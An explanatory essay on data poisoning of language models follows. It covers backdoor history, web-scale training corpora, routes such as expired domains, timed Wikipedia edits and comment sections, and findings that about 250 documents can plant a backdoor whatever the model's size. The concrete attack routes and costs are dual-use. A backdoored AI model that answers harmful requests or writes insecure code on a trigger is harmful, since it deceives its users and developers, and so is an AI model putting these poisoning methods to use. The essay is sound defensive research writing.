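# Why data poisoning remains a problem when models learn from massive datasets

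## What data poisoning is and why large datasets invite it

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker does not need access to the model, only control over some of its training data. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes attackers gaining this control by inserting new samples or modifying existing ones. This is unusually easy to imagine for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them mostly on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish.

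Poisoned examples can do more damage than the ordinary errors in every large dataset because an attacker chooses them for their effect. Accidental errors, such as mislabelled images and garbled pages, pull the model in different directions and largely cancel out. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) compared the two on a small scale in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two categories, to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart using 100 training images. Then they added one image with the wrong label, as a random labelling mistake would, and adjusted the image step by step to raise the classifier's error. In the runs they present, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the wrong label alone had caused. Their attacker knew the learning algorithm and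 the training data, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

Prompt injection, which people often confuse with poisoning, happens when the model is already in use. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text while working on a user's request. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Removing the text stops the attack, whereas poisoning changes the model's weights (the numerical values that training adjusts), so its effect can last after the page that carried the poison is gone.

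An attacker can also tamper with a finished model directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. This requires control over the model's weights, so a supplier who offers a model for download could do it, but someone who only runs a website could not.

A hypothetical company builds a travel assistant, starting with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word. The company then moves to post-training, the later stages that turn the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning), comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training), and tasks that earn a reward when the model succeeds (reinforcement learning). Some months earlier, a hotel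 owner had published 300 web pages in which every mention of a certain village came with the false claim that all the rival hotels nearby had closed, and the company's crawler collected them. The finished assistant gives sound advice except when a question mentions the village, in which case it tells the user that the rival hotels have closed.

That learned behaviour is a backdoor, and the village's name is its trigger. If testers ask the assistant 200 questions containing the name and get the false answer 180 times, the attack success rate is 90%. If they ask 200 travel questions without the name, they find nothing wrong. The poison count is 300 documents, which gives a poison rate of 0.00001% in a training set of 3 billion documents.

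Some attackers try to ruin the model's overall performance rather than plant a backdoor. NIST notes that developers can usually detect this by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, which fall sharply. A backdoor leaves those measures roughly unchanged.

Data poisoning is older than language models. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added common English words to spam messages so that a filter learning from them would treat those words as signs of spam. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 85% to 67% in one configuration and from 94% to 84% in another, so it rejected more legitimate mail. (NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, gives 2006–2010, but the 2004 experiment fits the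 definition.) Few people were alarmed by the early attacks. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks on spam filters and judged poisoning real "but either impractical or defeatable". Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a mailing-list post about a newer attack that needed only 1% of the training messages, said he had not seen spammers use the technique. The 2012 work on support vector machines made it possible to calculate which examples would do damage instead of guessing. Backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed limits whenever a particular sticker was on the sign, though their attacker ran the whole training process. The attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues,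 2017) knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, but still reached an attack success rate above 90% by adding about 50 images to a face-recognition set of some 600,000.

### From hand-checked examples to web crawls

A determined person could have looked through most of the data in those experiments. That stopped being true as developers turned to the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe how datasets grew from thousands of carefully curated examples to billions of crawled samples, and they consider it infeasible to check each one by hand. One of their examples, LAION-5B, lists five billion image addresses with captions.

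Text corpora are at least as large. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo models, so the numbers for its recent release are unusually complete. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 252.6 billion web documents. They filtered these automatically, removed duplicates, and added academic papers, code and other sources, which left a pool of 9.97 billion documents. The final pretraining mix contained 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

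*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Web documents were again the largest component, and the newest material dated from March 2026. Roughly 70% of the corpus came from Nemotron, a family of datasets that Nvidia had already assembled, so the model's developers did not select much of the data themselves. Machine translation can also enlarge a corpus. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a team translated 155 million English documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens. A poisoned English page could reappear in dozens of languages, although the poison might not survive translation.

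Some developers give up scale for reproducibility and provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and who could have changed it. *Manacá-1B* (2026), for example, presents a Brazilian-Portuguese model trained on a deliberately small, curated and openly licensed corpus. That corpus still holds about 20.1 billion tokens in 33.7 million documents.

The table below compares these sizes by how long one person would take to go through them, spending ten seconds on each item and working 2,000 hours a year.

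| Dataset | Items | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Spam-filter test, Stern and colleagues, 2004 | 2,893 e-mails | 8 hours |
| Digit classifier, Biggio and colleagues, 2012 | 100 training images | 17 minutes |
| Face recognition, Chen and colleagues, 2017 | about 600,000 images | 10 months |
| Ettinger and colleagues, 2025 | 3.87 billion documents | about 5,400 years |
| *Manacá-1B*, 2026 | 33.7 million documents | 47 years |

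Ten seconds may be enough for a checker to spot a wrong label on a photograph, but the average document in the Portuguese corpus is about 600 tokens long. A checker can't read that much in ten seconds, let alone judge whether the writer had a hidden purpose.

Developers train on data they haven't read because more data makes better models and because most of the errors in it seem to do little harm. A common rule of thumb, used in the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter (an adjustable value in the model). Carlini and colleagues estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens. Developers now go well past the rule of thumb. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and saw about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main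 pretraining run, or around 170 per parameter, and Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3, a comparable model from Alibaba, used roughly six times as many tokens as Olmo 3. No hand-picked collection is nearly that large. Carlini and colleagues also cite research in which neural networks withstood large amounts of random label noise, and in which noisy data even helped models handle unfamiliar inputs. That research concerned accidental errors, however, and they stress that a minuscule amount of noise is enough to cause targeted mistakes when an adversary designs it.

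### The argument and the case for dilution

Together, these facts suggest that poisoning will remain a problem as long as models learn from web-scale data.

1. Nobody can read the data. Developers inspect samples and run automatic filters, but people see only a tiny fraction of the documents.
2. Strangers can write to its sources. Web pages, encyclopedias and code repositories all carry the work of people whom the developer has never met.
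3. A few examples can be enough. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 images, or 0.008% of the training samples.
4. Ordinary tests miss the result. The street-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, so a customer who tried it on normal photographs would have had no reason to reject it.
5. Later training does not reliably remove it. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs instead of American ones, the new classifier's accuracy still dropped by 25% on average whenever the trigger appeared.

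The argument needs all five premises. If developers could screen every document, or if routine post-training erased what attackers planted, poison would still be a nuisance but would seldom reach users. Each premise is open to challenge. Software might catch poison in a corpus too large for people to read. Strangers may be able to write to the sources but rarely try to poison them; in 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The premise about later training depends on the word "reliably", since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor somewhat.

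It is also unclear how far the older experiments apply to language models. Much of the evidence above comes from image classifiers, and a backdoor that survives retraining on Swedish road signs is little evidence by itself that one would survive a chatbot's post-training. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites benchmark results in which attack success varied substantially with the training procedure, the model's architecture and the dataset. Demonstrations on language models therefore deserve much more weight than the early work.

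The most natural objection is that a large dataset protects the model. If a model learns from trillions of clean tokens, a handful of bad documents should have little effect. Stern and colleagues reasoned this way about spam filters in 2004. They expected the effect of their attack on an existing filter to be inversely proportional to the amount of unpolluted mail it had learned from, and they thought only new filters, which hadn't yet learned from any clean mail, would be highly vulnerable.

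Later researchers built the same intuition into their experiments by letting the attacker control a fixed percentage of the training data. A poison rate of 0.1% means three messages in the 2004 e-mail collection but almost four million documents in the Olmo 3 mix. Publishing four million pages and getting them all past the filters is much harder than sending three e-mails. If the required poison rate stays constant as datasets grow, a few examples are less likely to be enough, and training on more data makes models safer.

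Souly and colleagues challenged the assumption by showing that about 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor, whether the model was small or twenty times larger. The 2004 reasoning also relied on a feature of spam that backdoors need not share. Stern and colleagues poisoned common words, which appear constantly in legitimate mail, so every clean message supplied evidence against the poison. If an attacker chooses a trigger that almost never appears in clean text, enlarging the corpus does not add such counterevidence.

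## How an outsider's text reaches a training set

Planting 250 documents doesn't help an attacker unless the documents reach the training set. The hotel owner in the earlier example published 300 pages, but a crawler still had to visit them, software had to extract their text, and the company's filters had to let them through. Most research on poisoning leaves out these steps. Carlini and colleagues describe a vast literature that assumes the attacker can already change the training data and studies the resulting damage. They found two ways an outsider could change the data without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect.

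### Expired addresses and frozen edits

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. The maintainers don't distribute the pictures themselves because storing them can take hundreds of terabytes and republishing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. Someone who downloads the pictures two years later may receive a different picture from the one the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, which they call split-view poisoning. It doesn't require breaking into anything, because website owners only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the lease and decide what every listed address on that domain delivers.

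In 2022 the team looked up the domains in ten datasets and found expired ones in each. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in the largest dataset to 6.48% in the oldest. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control over 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (roughly 40,000) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had expired before its release.

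An expired address is useful to an attacker only if people still download from it. To see whether anyone did, the researchers bought six domains per dataset, answered every request with an error message and kept a log. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. An image-recognition model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

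Their other attack, frontrunning, targets the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on instead of the live site. Wikipedia publishes these snapshots on a regular schedule, and a malicious edit that is in place when an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on the site within minutes, but that doesn't change a copy already made. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. Without making any edits, they compared their predictions with 18 months of records showing how long volunteers took to undo bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

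The researchers acknowledge that nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users. The estimate still matters because an attacker with a narrow aim would need to poison only a tiny fraction of that amount.

Some maintainers responded, and six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user reject any image that has changed. The researchers added the check to the most popular download tool. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the first version of the paper. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested randomising the order of articles or holding each snapshot back until moderators had corrected it, but they report no change to the snapshots.

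They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. In one dataset of about three million images, only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, millions of domains hosted at least one altered image, so they could inspect only a small sample. They found nothing malicious in the few thousand domains they checked.

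### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, but it accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. Most of the rest of Dolma 3 comes from ordinary websites, so an attacker would have to get text onto sites they don't own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an obvious way to do this, which is to post in comment sections.

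They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in training data by following it through each stage that a web page goes through. They took the pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw text from, and used the software that prepared Dolma 3 for the later stages. The table applies their rates to 100,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
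|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rule-based filters for length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The 3.4% figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages. Text extraction strips out menus and other clutter but keeps comments 71.9% of the time. The three filters together let through 5.5% of what reaches them. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750.

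To get 250 poisoned documents into the final set, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated commenting. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have any comments, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than the number of pages visited.

Other parts of the estimate probably overstate what an attacker could do. In a separate count of pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without an account. The researchers also never posted on a real website, because that could have harmed its users. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages, and checked on their own test sites that a posted comment would appear in the extracted text. On a real site, a spam filter or moderator might remove the comment before a crawler arrives, and editing stored copies doesn't test for that.

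The filters removed most of the pages, though apparently not because they detected the poison. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues also had a model revise the inserted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This suggests that whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it.

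All of this comes from a single open pipeline built for English. A developer of a multilingual model would have no reason to use the English filter, which removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. The large laboratories also run their own crawlers and filters, so the share of pages that survive could be higher or lower.

Advertisements failed almost completely as a route into training data, although anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. The crawler saves a page before its scripts run, when nearly all the slots are empty. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but the advertisements usually sat in separate frames that text extraction can't read. The little text that appeared came from the advertising platforms themselves.

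### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph. Random characters, which an attacker might use to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents. Poison that relied on repeating a question word for word survived in 1.0%, and in examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%. False or slanted claims in ordinary prose survived much more often. A claim that one company was better than its rival remained in 65.3% of the rewritten documents.

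A paraphrasing model is supposed to preserve meaning, so it preserved the false claim too. This result complicates the estimate of 190,000 pages, because the figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, whose main experiments trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Rewriting nearly eliminates that kind of poison. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to make a model repeat a false claim. Graf and colleagues did shift small models' preferences between companies, but they set the amount of poison as a share of the training tokens.

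### Ways into post-training

Post-training uses far less data, often only thousands of examples. Fewer people can contribute to it, but each example they contribute has much more influence. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) lists several ways developers have collected such data. Contractors wrote questions and solutions for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Other groups offered free access to a chatbot and kept the conversations.

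Furukawa and Oprea tested what a dishonest contributor could do by adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 honest ones and training a model on the mixture. They designed the examples to make the model repeat other contributors' questions, which might contain private or valuable material. In one configuration, the share of those questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%. The best filter they tried missed most of the poisoned examples.

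If a developer trains a deployed model on users' ratings, those users help decide which answers it learns to prefer, even if they write no training examples. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, was an early warning. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because hostile users had got it to post inflammatory and offensive messages.

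Developers also train on text that other models wrote, which makes its source harder to trace. Furukawa and Oprea consider an attacker who can only chat with a company's model. The attacker writes the questions, the model writes the answers, and the company saves both for training. Sources are also hard to trace when a trusted model rewrites web pages, because the new text may repeat a claim from a stranger's comment.

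### People who say they are poisoning AI

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to hide links leading AI crawlers to deliberately faulty code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the organisers see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. Landymore could not say how many websites would take part or whether developers would filter the code out.

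According to the Register article quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, Poison Fountain was inspired by an October 2025 Anthropic paper on poisoning. This is evidently the paper by Souly and colleagues. If so, the organisers concluded more from it than it supports. The paper used a few hundred documents to plant backdoors, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, which takes far more material and is easier for a developer to notice.

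A Reddit community devoted to poisoning gathered 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Coordinated posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a while DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story to people who asked whether he was dead. Reddit took no action against the community, which it considers satire.

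The error appeared in the summary too soon for training to have caused it. Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when a user asks a question, then write an answer from what they find. As with prompt injection, the effect of a false page ends when the page disappears or the operator blocks the site. The effect can begin as soon as a search engine lists the page, whereas training takes months.

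People often use "poisoning" both for planting text in training data and for planting text that a chatbot finds through live search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a reporter who published a web page falsely ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Although the title refers to training data, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through live search, so we can learn very little from the episode about whether such a page would survive curation and change a trained model.

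### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected poisoning by a state involves the same confusion. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers now call this tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

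Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted this. They objected that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, relied on obscure ones, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that labelled it disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Almost all the citations came in response to questions about narrow details that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers attributed this to data voids, topics on which a search finds little reliable material, and found little sign of deliberate grooming.

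A far larger study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), points in the same direction. It reports nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. By contrast, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. That study deliberately used topics with little mainstream coverage, so its result fits the data-void explanation better than the idea that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in general.

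None of these percentages isolates what a model learned in training. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has usually found that page by searching. A low rate of false answers may only mean that post-training has taught the model to be careful. The data-void explanation is also mainly about search. To find out whether the propaganda affected a model's weights, researchers have to examine training data and test models that cannot search.

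DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest. The lab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found 37 articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 pages a year later. Those 40,000 pages are a tiny share of the roughly two billion items in each Common Crawl release. They far exceed 250, but that figure applies to rare triggers, whereas an enormous amount of other text is about the war in Ukraine.

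DFRLab then tested whether archived propaganda had reached a model. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, which has been pretrained but not turned into a chatbot. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which made a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The test could not show whether the Pravda network's articles had reached the model, because Meta's training data ended in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later.

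A page's presence in the archive did not guarantee that the model would learn it. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Common Crawl did not capture articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media, because their sites load each article with a script. It saved empty pages instead, just as it saved empty advertising slots. Some press releases on the same sites were plain text, and the model reproduced one of them almost word for word.

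These tests show that text from state media and paid publicity can pass through a major developer's curation and leave a detailed trace in the model's weights. They don't show that the model would repeat the biological-laboratories story as fact if a user asked about it. RT may also have written its article to mislead human readers rather than to influence AI. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" therefore goes further than its evidence of deliberate poisoning.

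Some developers have started to block the network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data excludes the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions. Blocking a domain does not remove copies of its claims elsewhere. In *“Pravda” Network*, the disinformation researchers at CheckFirst counted more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. These links do not show that false claims were copied, but an editor who cites a page may also repeat its claims in the Wikipedia article.

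The strongest evidence that a government can affect trained models concerns ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, with state-coordinated news. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. After pretraining experiments and tests of commercial models, they conclude that state control of media shapes models' output, an effect they call "institutional influence". This counts as data poisoning only if someone published the material in order to change a model. It also involved millions of documents, while a backdoor might need hundreds.

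Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which harmful poison entered the pretraining data of a deployed frontier model and changed its behaviour. Outsiders would have difficulty confirming one because most frontier developers don't publish their training data. Researchers can search Common Crawl, but they can't see which pages survived a developer's filters. In the large audits, researchers question models about propaganda they already know of. To find a backdoor, they would have to guess its trigger.

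## Why more clean data does not wash out a backdoor

Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a small or a large model. In their main experiments, they trained language models from scratch on partly poisoned text.

### 250 documents at every size

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 runs in all.

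The poison taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means each token is as hard to guess as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

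The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The table gives the results for 250 documents on the standard amount of text. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from the curves in the summary published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
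|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by 260 billion gives the 0.00016% in the last row. If the attack had required the same poison rate in the largest model as in the smallest, it would have taken about 5,400 documents. The backdoor was weakest in the smallest model, even though the poison rate was highest there. With 500 documents that difference disappeared, and all four model sizes finished with a rise between 355 and 460.

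The timing of the backdoor's appearance also depended on the number of poisoned documents. In the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to climb after the model had seen roughly 150 to 250 of them, whether the training set was half, equal to or double the standard size. In the two largest models, it began to climb after about 100 to 125, which would explain why 100 documents were not quite enough.

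The comparison between model sizes has a weakness, because the larger models were also trained on more data. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, that could hide a dilution effect of about the same strength. The runs on half and double the text help because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model, but they cover only a fourfold range and only the two smallest models.

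### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of settings in experiments that needed less compute. In one set, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and added poison that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. A model adjusts its weights once per batch of training examples. The researchers varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5% of the examples by changing how many poisoned examples went into a batch and how often a poisoned batch came up. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

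They also started from copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through its original training run, halfway through, and just before the end. The last copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples.

The fine-tuning experiments covered the widest range of dataset sizes. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. As they enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the models still refused. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German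 in more than 80% of tests, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

Clean data had a small effect in these runs. Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their results, and in the equation for Llama, the number of poisoned examples required rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that equation, a training set a hundred times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that many other equations would fit about as well, so the exact figure is unreliable, but any curve that fits these runs has to be nearly flat.

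### How the clean data drops out

A simplified learner shows why this can happen. Suppose it is flexible enough to learn a separate answer for each kind of input. For one kind, its training set holds *k* poisoned examples with the attacker's answer and *m* clean examples with the correct one. A language model trains by raising the probability it gives to the text in front of it. If *p* is the probability it gives to the attacker's answer, the training loss from this kind of input, which the learner tries to make as small as possible, is

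−*k* log *p* − *m* log(1 − *p*).

The loss is smallest where *k*/*p* = *m*/(1 − *p*), and solving for *p* gives

*p* = *k*/(*k* + *m*).

The total size of the training set does not affect the result. Suppose the training set contains the hotel owner's 300 pages about the village and 2,700 honest pages on the same question. The model then gives the false answer 10% of the time. Adding a billion pages about football and chemistry does not change that figure, but adding another 2,700 honest pages about the village's hotels lowers it to about 5%.

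For a trigger word that the attacker has invented, *m* is zero and *p* is 1, however much ordinary text the developer adds.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, make this idea more rigorous. They treat a poisoned training set as a weighted mixture of clean and backdoored data and prove limits on the errors of a model trained on it. They find that a backdoor works best where clean data is sparsest, but warn that a low poison rate can make it unreliable, which seems to support dilution. Their upper limit on the model's error with triggered inputs has two parts: the model's general learning error divided by the poison rate, and a term that depends on how far the clean data extends in the direction of the trigger.

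If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, the poison rate falls as the training set grows, but the learning error usually falls too. If both shrink in inverse proportion to the size of the training set, their effects cancel out, and that part depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The other part disappears if no clean data extends far enough towards the triggered inputs. If some does, a falling poison rate makes that part larger, and adding clean data can weaken the backdoor.

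In the simplified learner, a single poisoned document should be enough when *m* is zero, but 100 were too few in every pretraining run. A neural network's weights change only slightly at each training step, so it must train on the poison repeatedly to learn the behaviour. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each Pythia batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that learning the backdoor depends partly on the number of successive training steps that include poison, though they leave this for others to test. The size of each step also matters. When they lowered the setting that controls it for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

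The formula also doesn't account for the order of the data. When the researchers put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, they needed more of it after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. In this case, clean data without the trigger did make the backdoor harder to learn, and the researchers have no good explanation for why. The effect nearly disappeared when they mixed the poison evenly through the training set, which is closer to what would happen with text from the web.

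### Room for an extra rule

The simplified learner can give any answer to any kind of input, but a real model has to fit the backdoor into the same weights as everything else it has learned. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when this is possible for classifiers that sort inputs into two categories. They define a classifier's memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that it could label in any way without changing its answers on ordinary data. If the capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, a backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

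A classifier that separates points on a sheet of paper with a straight line shows why the spread of clean data matters. If clean points cover the whole sheet, any movement of the line puts some of them on the wrong side, so there is no room for a backdoor. If they all lie along a single streak, the line can pivot where it crosses the streak, which changes the labels of large empty areas without changing the label of any clean point. An attacker can put triggered inputs in those areas.

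Manoj and Blum also prove how many poisoned examples are sufficient. The number is of the order of

(*V* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*,

where *ε* is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, *δ* is the probability that the whole attack fails, and *V* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated a pattern this type of classifier can fit. The number of clean examples is missing from the formula, and the theorem holds for any amount of clean data. Manoj and Blum pointed out that the poison could therefore be a vanishingly small fraction of the training set, four years before Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

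Large neural networks can memorise even randomly assigned labels, so they probably have plenty of spare capacity. But the theorem does not cover language models directly, because it assumes two categories and a learner that fits its training data perfectly. It also gives no reason to expect 250 documents to be enough at every model size, because the number of poisoned examples it guarantees to be enough grows with *V*, which grows with the complexity of the model.

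Experiments suggest that larger models are easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets included 25 to 100 poisoned examples. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, another gave them a political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and more of the bias (p = 0.022). The backdoor showed the same trend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

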